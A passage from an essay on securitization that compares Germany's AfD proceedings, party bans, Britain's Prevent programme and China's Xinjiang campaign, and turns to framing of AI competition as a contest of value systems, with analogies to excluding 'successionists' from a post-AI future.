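VG Köln found it sufficiently certain that people within the AfD were working against the free democratic basic order, but it was not convinced that these efforts shaped the party as a whole. Many statements by party representatives were derogatory enough to create a strong suspicion that the party was hiding its real aims, but a strong suspicion justifies only the lower classification. The judges suggested that the service use intelligence methods to find out whether the suspicion was correct.

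The court applied a demanding standard. The service had relied partly on the party's talk of "remigration", a word that some on the far right use for expelling whole groups of people. The judges found that the AfD used it in different senses, and that several of the cited posts called for something the law already allows or could allow. One AfD politician had called for pupils from immigrant families to lose the right to education, but the court treated this as an isolated outburst because the demand had not entered the party's election programmes and had found little public support. The service had collected more statements than before, but the court found them too similar in kind to those that had supported the earlier suspicion.

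The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Many politicians are waiting for the outcome, although it will not decide whether the AfD is banned and a ban application doesn't legally depend on the service's label.

Pressure for an application grew during 2026. In August, at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter demanding one without delay, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Mehr als eine Million Unterschriften für Prüfung von AfD-Verbot* (2026) reported that by November the campaign group Campact had collected more than a million signatures calling for a ban to be examined. Campact also cited a June report in which the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, concluded that the AfD was unconstitutional. The wider public seems less convinced.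 A May 2026 poll shown in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* found 47 percent against a ban, 38 percent in favour and 15 percent undecided.

Deutschlandfunk's *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reports that Thuringia's interior minister, the Social Democrat Georg Maier, called the AfD the greatest current danger to democracy. This is a securitizing move, but so far it has not persuaded the people whose votes matter. Maier and his allies wanted the interior ministers' conference in early December to set up a working group to assess the evidence. According to dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026), the proposal did not reach the official agenda because it lacked broad support among the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party. Federal interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said the way to get rid of the AfD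 was to govern well, not to ban it. *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* reports that the conference ended without a joint decision on the party.

According to Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026), the AfD's co-leader Alice Weidel nevertheless expects a ban application in 2027 and says that supporters of a ban are collecting votes in the Bundesrat. Much may depend on Saxony-Anhalt, where the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund was due to stand for election as state premier on 8 December 2026. If he won, he would be the first AfD politician to lead a state government. Other politicians have prepared for this with measures well short of a ban. The Bundestag has passed a reform that would let the authorities restrict intelligence cooperation with an individual state if important security interests are at risk. The interior ministers have given up their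 unanimity rule, so decisions now need the support of only 13 of the 16 states.

Some lawyers worry more about the effects of a successful ban than about losing the case. One is Christoph Möllers, a constitutional lawyer who took part in the NPD proceedings. According to *AfD-Finanzen im Visier*, an article in the right-wing magazine *Freilich*, he argued in a November 2026 interview with *Die Zeit* that banning the AfD would remove nearly half the members of Saxony-Anhalt's parliament and so call its legitimacy into question. He now prefers to withdraw the party's state funding, which would let its members keep their seats. He doesn't think this would be much easier to win in court, since the applicants would still have to prove the party's aims.

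### Whether a democracy should do this

Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) cautiously defends restricting antidemocrats. Kirshner argues that they have a real interest in taking part in politics and don't lose their right to do so by holding the wrong beliefs. Others may restrict them when they threaten other people's ability to participate, and only as far as that threat requires. Even a justified exclusion wrongs someone to a degree, and the democracy has to take responsibility for it. It should therefore aim at a politics in which everyone can take part, including the people it has excluded. On a similar view of the post-AI future, successionists could lose access to something dangerous and still have a claim to a share.

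The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who is also broadly sympathetic to militant democracy, points out that a democracy strong enough to ban an extremist party may not need to, and that by the time it does, it may no longer be able to. The NPD is a good example of a party that a democracy can ban but may not need to. The AfD could become strong enough to prevent a ban, though with a fifth of the national vote it is still far from being able to stop one in the Bundestag or the courts. A party may for a time be both strong enough to be dangerous and weak enough to ban, but nobody can be sure when that period starts or ends.

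Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman reject the approach more fundamentally in *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* (2018). They see an elitist distrust of ordinary voters in Loewenstein's theory, and he did end his articles by calling for a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy. They also object that exclusion subjects some citizens to the arbitrary power of others. Drawing on the interwar jurist Hermann Heller, they propose protecting democracy by reducing the social and economic inequalities that turn people against it. This seems sensible as a long-term policy, but it offers little to a government facing a well-organised antidemocratic party a year before an election. The two approaches can also be combined. Giovanni Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* (2005) found that the interwar European democracies that survived strong extremist challenges, such as Finland and Belgium,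 combined repression with efforts to bring some of the extremists' supporters back into ordinary politics.

### What bans achieve

The effects of bans are hard to measure because governments choose which parties to ban and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. After West Germany's two bans, no openly neo-Nazi party ever entered the Bundestag and the communists remained marginal, but there are other possible explanations. Wages rose rapidly in the 1950s, the mainstream parties took in many former Nazis, and most communist voters had left the Communist Party before the 1956 ban. That ban also caused considerable hardship. Alexander von Brünneck, in his 1978 study of the prosecution of communists in West Germany, estimated that there were well over 100,000 investigations up to 1968, although only several thousand ended in convictions. In 1968 communists founded a new party,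 and the authorities let it operate.

When a party has many committed supporters, a successor usually appears. Czechoslovakia moved against its German Nazi party in 1933. A new movement under Konrad Henlein took over much of its following and won about two-thirds of the German vote in 1935. In Belgium, courts convicted organisations linked to the Vlaams Blok of racism in 2004. The party relaunched itself as Vlaams Belang, which won more than a fifth of the Flemish vote in 2024.

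Turkey banned Refah's successor too, in 2001. A group of its politicians led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then founded the Justice and Development Party, which dropped much of the Islamist programme and won the 2002 election. For several years this seemed to show that a ban can moderate a movement. Erdoğan's later concentration of power makes that reading much less convincing, although the bans may still have changed what his party was willing to say. In 2008 six of the eleven Constitutional Court judges voted to dissolve the Justice and Development Party, one short of the required majority, and the court cut its state funding instead.

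Spain may offer the strongest argument for banning a party. Its Supreme Court outlawed Batasuna in 2003 because of its ties to the Basque armed group ETA. ETA gave up violence in 2011, and a successor party that rejected violence gained legal status the next year. Police work and exhaustion with the conflict surely contributed, but the ban did give Basque separatists a clear choice. They could return to politics by giving up support for violence, without giving up their belief in independence.

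Tim Bale, who compared bans in Turkey, Spain and Belgium in 2007, concluded that bans do not necessarily backfire. In a better-controlled study of a milder measure, Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese found that a Dutch court's 2009 decision to have the politician Geert Wilders prosecuted for hate speech raised support for his party by a few percentage points among some groups of voters. Overall, the evidence suggests that bans can disrupt an organisation and cut off its money, at least for a while, but it gives much less reason to think that they change what its supporters believe.

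### What a court asks for

To exclude a party, German officials must do more than declare it a mortal danger, though AI controllers could exclude a value system that way. The AfD case shows how much this requirement matters.

Democracies need evidence that the accused party can answer. The intelligence service announced its classification of the AfD in a press release without first hearing the party, and the AfD says it saw the underlying report only after it had sued. But in court its lawyers could dispute particular quotations and allege factual errors, such as a reference to a local branch that they said did not exist. The judges then explained in a public order, with page references to the service's report, which statements they found convincing. If a claim that successionists are dangerous rested on an AI company's confidential risk assessment, nobody could dispute or evaluate the evidence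 in this way.

Accusers also have to persuade judges who don't work for them. The Cologne judges ruled against a federal agency and threatened it with a fine of up to 10,000 euros for each violation. The Bundestag and Bundesrat elect the constitutional judges, who are therefore less detached from politics than this may suggest, but they don't gain the seats that a banned party loses. A company that excluded a value system from the post-AI future might be both accuser and judge, and might also receive part of the excluded group's share.

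The capability test would protect most unpopular value systems today. A few thousand successionists with no army and no control over advanced AI look more like the NPD than like Refah. But the test works only if there is time to see a threat grow. A party needs years to win elections, whereas a group that stole or built a very capable AI system might become dangerous within weeks, and its opponents could cite that risk to justify acting early. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to the controllers, who already have the capability.

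Finally, German law offers several steps between doing nothing and a ban, from observation to the loss of public funds. Even a ban, which dissolves the party, leaves its former supporters their homes, savings and votes, and they can support another party at the next election. Denying the people who hold a value system any share of the future would take most of this away.

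## How states came to treat religious and ethnic identity as extremism

German courts consider a party's aims and whether it could achieve them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, counter-terrorism officials in many countries began trying to identify individuals who might one day support or commit violence. People who haven't yet done anything leave little evidence, so officials looked at their beliefs, and then at habits and clothing that seemed to go with those beliefs. Britain and China both did this. In Britain most such suspicions are dropped after a review, but in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, they helped put a very large number of people in detention.

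### Terrorist lists

On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required all states to make terrorism and its financing serious crimes. The resolution did not define terrorism, so each government could largely decide whom the new laws covered. Governments also added to their lists of terrorist organisations. Listing a group usually freezes its money and makes supporting it a crime. In some countries, that crime includes expressing support in public.

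Britain's ban on Palestine Action shows that a listing can reach people who only express support for a group, though the case did not concern religion. The government banned the protest group, whose members had damaged military aircraft and arms factories, in July 2025. Within weeks, police were arresting people for displaying a slogan. According to Arab News' *Palestine Action ban drives surge in UK terror-related arrests*, police made 3,867 terrorism-related arrests in the year to June 2026, 3,630 of them for allegedly expressing support for the group, often by holding a sign or wearing a T-shirt. LondonLovesBusiness' *British terror arrests explode by more than 1,500%* reports that 704 of that year's arrests had led to charges. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026, the Court of Appeal upheld the ban in June, and the Supreme Court has since heard a further appeal.

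### A theory of how people become terrorists

After residents of Spain and Britain carried out the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005, officials wanted to know how apparently ordinary people had become killers. The usual answer was "radicalization", a process with stages that an observer might recognise. *Radicalization in the West* (2007), by Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt of the New York Police Department, described four stages, ending with preparation for an attack. Its signs of the second stage included growing a beard, wearing traditional Islamic clothing, giving up cigarettes and alcohol, and becoming active in community causes.

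Silber and Bhatt started from people involved in known plots and worked backwards. Many of these men may have grown beards, but so had a vast number of men who never hurt anyone, and the report did not study them for comparison. Its cases are therefore almost no help in estimating how likely a bearded man is to be a terrorist. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study political violence, separate radical opinions from radical action, because most people with extreme opinions never act on them and some attackers never held strong opinions. The theory also found little support in New York, where the commander of a police unit that gathered information on Muslim neighbourhoods testified in 2012 that the unit had not produced a single terrorism lead in his six years in charge.

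Prison psychologists derived a list of 22 factors from work with a small number of convicted extremists. Some of the factors, such as a need for identity, meaning and belonging, apply to most teenagers. British officials then used a version of the list to assess people who had committed no offence. In 2016 the Royal College of Psychiatrists called on the government to publish the evidence behind the list.

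### Prevent and the duty to report

Prevent, the British programme that aims to stop people from becoming terrorists, has existed in some form since 2003, according to the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026). In the programme's early years, the government funded local councils partly according to how many Muslims lived in their areas. In 2011 it widened the programme from violence to extremism in general. It defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", such as democracy and the rule of law, so someone could now count as an extremist because of opinions alone.

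Since 2015, the law has required schools, universities, hospitals, councils, prisons and the police to help prevent people from being drawn into terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) explains how a case proceeds. A teacher worried about a pupil first consults the school's safeguarding lead and may then send a referral to the police. Specialist officers assess the referral and pass it to a local panel called Channel if they see a risk of radicalisation. The panel, which can include social workers and health staff, may offer mentoring, religious guidance or help with finding work. A referral does not create a criminal record. The person, or a parent if the person is under 18, must consent to the help, but if they refuse, the police manage any remaining risk.

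The first official figures appeared in the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2017). The table compares them with those in the Home Office's 2025 edition and with the figures for the year to September 2025, as given by Henrys, in *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent*, and in ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*. All percentages are shares of referrals.

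| | Year to March 2016 | Year to March 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 7,631 | 8,778 | 10,293 |
| Concern about Islamist extremism | 65% | 10% | 8% |
| Concern about right-wing extremism | 10% | 21% | 20% |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| Adopted by the panel | No comparable figure | 17% | 18% |
| Accepted or received support | 5% | About 9% | 9–10% |

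Roughly four in five Prevent referrals never reach a panel, and the National Audit Office explains in *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* that officers had usually found no risk of radicalisation. The review seems to be doing its job, as defenders of Prevent can point out, but it also seems true, as critics can reply, that thousands of people a year, many of them children, come to the attention of counter-terrorism police for no good reason.

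Early figures suggest that people reported Muslims more readily than others. In the year to March 2016, about 5 percent of people referred over Islamist extremism received Channel support (264 of 4,997), compared with 13 percent of those referred over right-wing extremism (99 of 759). If teachers and police had applied the same standard to both groups, we might expect similar rates, although differences in who accepted support could explain part of the gap. Middle East Eye's *What Prevent referral figures don't say* criticized the "excessive scrutiny" of Muslim children at the time, including 1,504 under 15. In the year to March 2025, panels adopted 26 percent of Islamist cases and 34 percent of right-wing ones. The gap was still about 8 percentage points, but the ratio of the right-wing rate to the Islamist rate had fallen from about 2.5 to about 1.3. The comparison is rough because the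 later figures count panels' decisions and the earlier ones count people who received support.

### Reviews that point in opposite directions

Prevent has since expanded to cover more people with no clear ideology. The National Audit Office found that only 30 percent of referrals in the year to September 2025 involved a clear, dominant extremist ideology, down from 73 percent in 2017. The change seems partly a response to the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. Education staff had referred the killer, Axel Rudakubana, to Prevent three times, but officials closed his case because he had no clear ideology. Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels* reports that a later review found they closed it too early. Looking for beliefs can therefore miss dangerous people as well as flag harmless ones.

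William Shawcross, whom the government appointed to review Prevent, concluded in 2023 that it paid too little attention to Islamist ideology and too much to people's personal vulnerabilities. Several human rights groups boycotted his review because of his earlier remarks about Islam. *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026), a report by the Children's Commissioner for England, raises almost the reverse concern, that children who are obsessed with violence but have no ideology get no help. The commissioner found that 79 percent of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 closed without going further in the programme. At least 65 percent of the cases from schools and colleges went back to them.

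In November 2026 the National Audit Office found evidence that Prevent helps many of the people it supports. The auditors also thought that proving the programme reduces terrorism was inherently difficult, and they declined to say whether it was good value for money. The Home Office and Counter Terrorism Policing still disagree about when fascination with violence should qualify someone for Channel, and the auditors saw a growing risk that local panels would decide similar cases differently.

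Officials still find it hard to separate beliefs from danger. Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* describes an internal paper that reportedly lists concern about immigration and opposition to liberal views of sexuality among features associated with "Christian extremism". The paper also reportedly acknowledges that no attack in Britain has had Christian extremism as its main motive. It reportedly says that wanting to combine Christian and national identity is not extreme in itself, and its criterion is instead support for violence or for overthrowing democracy. That distinction is reasonable, but a busy official with a list of associated features might not always apply it.

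### China's "three evils"

China's government groups terrorism, separatism and extremism together as the "three evils". This grouping became an international legal category on 15 June 2001, three months before the September 11 attacks, when China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed the Shanghai Convention. The Convention defined extremism as using violence to seize or keep power, change the constitutional order or attack public security, so praying or dressing in a particular way was not enough to make someone an extremist.

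After September 2001 China presented its conflict with Uyghur separatists as part of the global struggle against terrorism. The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people, made up about half of Xinjiang's population. In a January 2002 paper, the Chinese government blamed "East Turkistan" forces for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths since 1990. That year the United States and the UN both listed the East Turkistan Islamic Movement as a terrorist organisation. Sean Roberts argues in *The War on the Uyghurs* (2020) that the group was tiny and barely able to carry out attacks, and that the listing gave China's claims undeserved credibility. In 2020 the US government dropped the group from one of its lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed. However, Uyghur militants did fight in Syria under a related name, so the threat was not simply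 invented.

Buzan and Wæver describe the global war on terror as a macrosecuritization, meaning that its referent object is larger than any single state and that it organises many smaller securitizations. The concept fits China's case well, because a government that could link a local opponent to al-Qaeda no longer had to persuade foreigners from scratch that the opponent was dangerous.

China also suffered attacks. In October 2013 a car drove into a crowd at Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing two tourists and the three people inside the car. Attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014. That May, attackers with vehicles and explosives killed 39 people at a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. Dawn's *China sets rules on beards, veils to combat extremism in Xinjiang* (2017) reports that hundreds of people had died in unrest there over several years. Beijing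 blamed militants and separatists, while rights groups said the violence was more a reaction to repression. Both explanations could be true of different incidents, and journalists had little freedom to investigate.

### From a campaign against violence to a list of habits

The day after the Urumqi market attack, the authorities began a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". In speeches to officials that spring, which were leaked and later excerpted in The New York Times, Xi Jinping compared religious extremism to a contagious disease that required painful treatment. He also warned officials not to discriminate against Uyghurs or try to eradicate Islam. But if extremism is contagious, officials have a reason to treat people who have no symptoms yet and to look for early signs in everyone.

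Local authorities soon circulated a list of 75 such signs. One was suddenly giving up smoking or drinking, which the New York police had also listed seven years earlier. Beards had aroused suspicion even earlier. In 2007 a court sentenced Nurtay Memet, a labourer, to five years in prison on a charge related to "superstition", according to CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. His wife believed police had detained him because of his beard.

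In March 2017 Xinjiang's legislature passed a regulation that prohibited many of these signs. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) quotes the regulation's definition of "extremism", which includes inciting hatred and advocating violence. But the regulation also defines "extremification", meaning speech and actions "under the influence of extremism" that spread radical religious ideology and interfere with normal life. The regulation's fifteen examples of forbidden conduct fall under this second definition, which does not require violence or support for it.

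The state newspaper China Daily openly announced the regulation in *New Xinjiang regulation aims to prevent extremism* (Mao and Cui, 2017). The article listed full-face coverings, long beards, and extending the idea of halal beyond food. It also listed forcing others not to associate with people from different ethnic groups, which many governments would object to. Nectar Gan of the South China Morning Post noted that the regulation banned "abnormal" beards without defining the term. The regulation also banned refusing to watch state television, keeping children out of state schools, giving children names that spread religious fanaticism, and marrying in a religious ceremony without completing the legal formalities. Its last item covered other words and acts of the same kind.

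The rules required many ordinary workers to help enforce them. According to the German broadcaster DW, staff at stations and airports had to "dissuade" women with covered faces from entering and report them to the police. Some cities already had similar bans, which officials had not always enforced strictly. The new rules applied to the whole region.

By then the authorities were sending large numbers of people to camps they called vocational training centres. The regulation did not mention these centres until the legislature amended it in October 2018, more than a year later.

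### The police platform

Police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that combines personal data and flags people for investigation. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers used with the system, and Cure53, a German security company, examined its code. The researchers could see what information the app prompted officers to record and what tasks it could assign them, but not how the central system flagged people as suspicious.

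The app prompted officers to collect details ranging from blood type to the colour of a person's car. It listed 36 types of people who needed attention, including those who had returned from abroad, donated to mosques with "enthusiasm", avoided their neighbours, or often used the back door instead of the front. It also checked for 51 internet tools, among them WhatsApp and software for evading censorship. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, an officer might have to visit and record a reason, such as a new appliance or building work.

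According to one leaked bulletin, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention. On these figures, about two-thirds of the people flagged were detained within days. In Britain, by contrast, four-fifths of referrals never reach a panel, and the panel can only offer help.

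### The Karakax list

The Karakax list is a leaked spreadsheet from a county in southern Xinjiang. It records the cases of 311 people whom officials had sent to the camps and includes information on hundreds of their relatives. Local committees described each person's family, friends and religious habits, gave a reason for the detention, and recommended whether to release them.

In February 2020, the BBC reported that officials had sent a 38-year-old woman to a camp because she had worn a veil some years earlier, and a 28-year-old man because he had clicked on a web link and accidentally landed on a foreign website. In a third case, the committee recommended that a 65-year-old man stay in the camp, noting in his file that his two daughters had worn veils in 2014 and 2015 and that his son showed "Islamic political leanings".

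The researcher Adrian Zenz found that the most common reason on the list was having more children than the rules allowed. Others included praying regularly, having relatives abroad, and applying for a passport without using it. Some people born in the 1980s or 1990s were listed simply as "untrustworthy". A few entries concerned past convictions or alleged links with violent groups, but most described conduct that counter-terrorism officers elsewhere would not investigate.

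China has dismissed the list as a fabrication. OHCHR examined it along with several other leaks and judged some of these documents highly likely to be authentic, but could not verify others. It used none of them as the only source for any finding.

### How many people

China has never published the number of people it held in the camps. The common estimate of about a million first rested on weak evidence. In 2018 the group Chinese Human Rights Defenders interviewed eight Uyghurs about their home villages, concluded that roughly a tenth of the residents were in camps, and applied that rate to a much larger population. Zenz reached a similar total from a table of detainees in about 68 counties that a Uyghur television station in Turkey had broadcast. Nobody could confirm where the table came from. Zenz later raised his estimate to 1.8 million, but called the new figure speculative.

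Later evidence makes a figure around a million more plausible. Police files leaked in 2022 cover a county near Kashgar where, by Zenz's calculation, more than 12 percent of ethnic minority adults were in a camp or prison in 2017 or 2018. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified more than 380 suspected detention sites from satellite images. The satellite evidence is independent of Zenz, whose work produced several of the other figures. But one county may not be typical, and a building's size does not show how many people are inside. It seems safe to say that at least hundreds of thousands of people were detained.

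Prison sentences are better documented. Official figures cited by Human Rights Watch show that prosecutors in Xinjiang had charged more than 540,000 people since 2017. That total covers all crimes and ethnic groups, so it isn't a count of political prisoners, but it is very high for a region of about 26 million people. Many of the camps later closed, and some of their inmates received long prison terms.

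### The UN's assessment and China's reply

In September 2018 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for unrestricted access to all regions of China. ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report* notes that three years later she still had no progress to report. She finally visited in May 2022, and her office published its assessment on 31 August, the last day of her term. The office had conducted 40 in-depth interviews, including 26 with people who said they had been detained or had worked in the region's facilities, and had compared them with official documents, satellite images and other research.

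According to Security Management's *UN Investigation Finds China Committed 'Serious Human Rights Violations' in Xinjiang*, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity. OHCHR accepted that some of the signs of extremism on China's lists, such as inciting people to "jihad", could be of legitimate concern, but the lists went far beyond these to cover ordinary religious and cultural life. Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* quotes OHCHR's finding that the restrictions had "a discriminatory component", because they often directly or indirectly affected Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim communities. The assessment did not address whether China had committed genocide, as the US government and an unofficial tribunal in London had claimed.

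China's UN mission published a long reply alongside the UN assessment. The reply, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*, attributed the findings to "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces". China maintains that the centres were schools, that all their students had graduated by the end of 2019, and that the law protects normal religious activity. It also points to the absence of terrorist attacks in the region since 2017. The campaign may well have prevented some attacks, since detaining a large part of the adult population would probably catch some people who were planning one. But this doesn't show that a woman's old veil was evidence of danger, or that a much narrower policy would have failed. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the assessment.

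Much of the legal basis for the campaign remains. In August 2024 the UN office said that many problematic laws and policies were still in place. In March 2026 China's national legislature adopted a nationwide Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress. The September 2025 draft promoted the use of Mandarin from preschool onwards, required parents to teach their children to love the Communist Party, and made people outside China legally liable for undermining ethnic unity. Because the law is framed more in terms of unity than terrorism, it may restrict a distinct identity without anyone having to claim that a particular Uyghur is dangerous.

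### When a habit became evidence

The table applies the parts of securitization theory to the two cases. This is a reconstruction, because neither government used these terms.

| | Britain | Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | People's lives, and from 2011 also "fundamental British values" | People's lives, China's territorial unity and Communist Party rule |
| Threat | Terrorism, then extremism, then susceptibility to either | The "three evils", then signs of Muslim piety and Uyghur identity |
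| Audience | Parliament, and the teachers, doctors and officials who refer people | Party officials and police, and to some extent foreign governments |
| Measures | A duty to refer, police assessment and voluntary support | Mass surveillance, camps and long prison sentences |

In both countries, officials first sought to protect people from violence, then added a second referent object, "British values" or national unity, that words or customs could threaten. A preacher can oppose British values in a sermon, and a language or style of dress can seem to threaten national unity. This let officials describe people who had no connection with violence as part of the threat.

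Police in New York and London might take a beard as a reason, though a poor one, to look more closely at someone, but they still had to ask whether he was dangerous. In Xinjiang, an "abnormal" beard was itself a violation after April 2017. Officials no longer had to decide whether the wearer was violent, so evidence that he was peaceful could not clear him. On the Karakax list, a veil counted against a woman even after she had stopped wearing it.

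Many Chinese officials were not easily convinced. The New York Times reported that Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, built camps but then quietly released more than 7,000 inmates. The party removed and prosecuted him. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang for failings in the "fight against separatism". Vuori's work on security claims in non-democratic systems helps explain this, since leaders who cannot do everything themselves need their subordinates to obey, and in Xinjiang they obtained that obedience partly through fear.

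People who regarded successionists as a threat would face the same temptation. Successionists have no record of violence, so anyone trying to find dangerous ones might look for signs such as the essays they read or the accounts they follow. IJOP relied on many officials to visit homes and type in answers. AI could collect and judge such signs with far fewer people, which would leave fewer chances for someone like Wang to release those who had done nothing.

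### What courts, press and review did

British courts have limited Prevent in several cases. In 2019 the Court of Appeal found part of the government's guidance to universities on outside speakers unlawful because it did not give enough weight to free speech. In 2020 the High Court ruled that London's police had acted unlawfully by keeping data on a boy referred to Prevent at age 11. In Xinjiang, courts worked with the campaign. In 2014 a court in Urumqi sentenced the Uyghur economist Ilham Tohti to life in prison for separatism. He had publicly criticised the government's ethnic policies but opposed violence and independence.

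Journalists in Britain can publish a leaked Home Office paper and ask the minister about it. Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur living in the Netherlands who helped make leaked documents from Xinjiang public in 2019, said she had received death threats. Reporters in Xinjiang worked under police surveillance, and people who spoke to them put their families at risk.

The British government also publishes figures that its critics can use against it, and an independent auditor and a children's commissioner can examine what officials do. China gave no formal answer when OHCHR asked it for specific data in March 2021.

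These British safeguards work slowly. Prevent had existed for more than a decade before the first detailed figures appeared, and a child may spend years on a police database before a judge orders the data removed. The safeguards also protect people best when the measure against them is mild and leaves them free to complain. Even if Xinjiang had had such safeguards, a detainee who could not contact a lawyer would have found them much harder to use.

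## How states present AI as a contest between value systems

After 2001, China could present its conflict with Uyghur separatists as part of a worldwide war on terror. Some American officials and AI developers now similarly describe competition with China as part of a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. If other people accept that description, a dispute about computer chips can become one about whose values will survive.

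### Conflicts that organise other conflicts

The Copenhagen School first focused on states and similar groups, which easily see one another as threats. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver used the idea of macrosecuritization to extend the theory to claims made on behalf of whole civilizations or all humanity.

The Cold War is the clearest example of states presenting a rivalry as a contest between value systems. NSC-68, a secret American policy paper of 1950, said that the fate "not only of this Republic but of civilization itself" was at stake. Soviet leaders made comparable claims for socialism. Each side believed that its doctrine would improve life everywhere, so both could treat wars in Korea, Vietnam and Angola as fronts in one struggle, even where local people were fighting mainly about land or independence. The Western allies accepted Portugal,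 then a dictatorship, as a founding member of NATO because opposing communism mattered more to them than free elections.

In September 2001 George W. Bush called the war on terror "civilization's fight", and the Russian and Chinese governments linked their own local enemies to it. The war on terror organised less of world politics than the Cold War had, since no superpower backed al-Qaeda. Still, each side used the other's words. Buzan and Wæver note that Bush spoke of a "crusade" once and quickly backed away from it, but Osama bin Laden cited the remark at least five times.

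"Democratic AI against authoritarian AI" has part of this structure. The referent object is larger than the United States, and the claim can cover separate disputes about chips, data centres and research visas. But mostly one side describes the contest this way. Soviet leaders wanted other countries to become communist, whereas China's government, in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, opposed "drawing ideological lines" to keep other countries from developing AI. Buzan and Wæver observe that liberal democracies readily see one another as alike, while communist states each tended to see themselves as the only true representatives of their doctrine. Authoritarian states may therefore barely form a camp on AI.

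The democratic camp is also loosely defined. In 2025 the Trump administration backed very large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both monarchies. Their willingness to buy American technology seems to have mattered more than how they were governed.

### Why fear of a rival defeats fear for humanity

During the Cold War, scientists and some politicians made the competing claim that nuclear weapons threatened both sides. The political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed the framework of existential security, asked in his doctoral dissertation why such claims so often fail. He counted a macrosecuritization as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority warned of an existential threat to humanity and offered a way out, but states did too little to remove the danger.

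Sears's dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, compared attempts to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. In each case he followed two competing stories, one about protecting humanity and one about protecting the nation. He thought three conditions decided which story the great powers believed: how stable the distribution of power was, how much influence interested groups had at home, and what leaders thought about the threat. If they believed the national story, their fear of "the Other" outweighed their fear of the shared danger, and they put their own security first.

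According to Gideon Futerman's essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, Sears looked at ten examples. Futerman describes four as at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The other six include climate change, biodiversity loss and AI. In the tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests that Sears could have added the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a case of great-power cooperation.

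With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether national framing causes cooperation to fail or merely accompanies the failure. Governments may think in national terms because a technology has great military value, which would make cooperation difficult however anyone described the technology. The ozone hole was an easier problem because manufacturers could replace the chemicals responsible and no army depended on them.

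Other scholars explain the failures differently. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* argues that life in a system of sovereign states inclines policymakers to "eternalize" dangers such as nuclear weapons or climate change, coming to see them as something humanity can live with indefinitely. One of its cases is the climate debate of 1987–1992, which produced a treaty without binding emissions cuts even though the rivalry between the superpowers was fading. This suggests that rivalry can't fully explain the failures.

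*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears by adding the role of timing. Its summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, explains that when the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin apparently never considered it. By the time more people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on nuclear weapons. Each generation also gets most of the benefits of deterrence and leaves much of the expected harm to its successors. The author thinks AI might follow the same pattern if every further step is profitable and carries only a small risk of disaster.

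### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work of a human expert, to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems, or superintelligence, would follow about a year later. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in the race to build it "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

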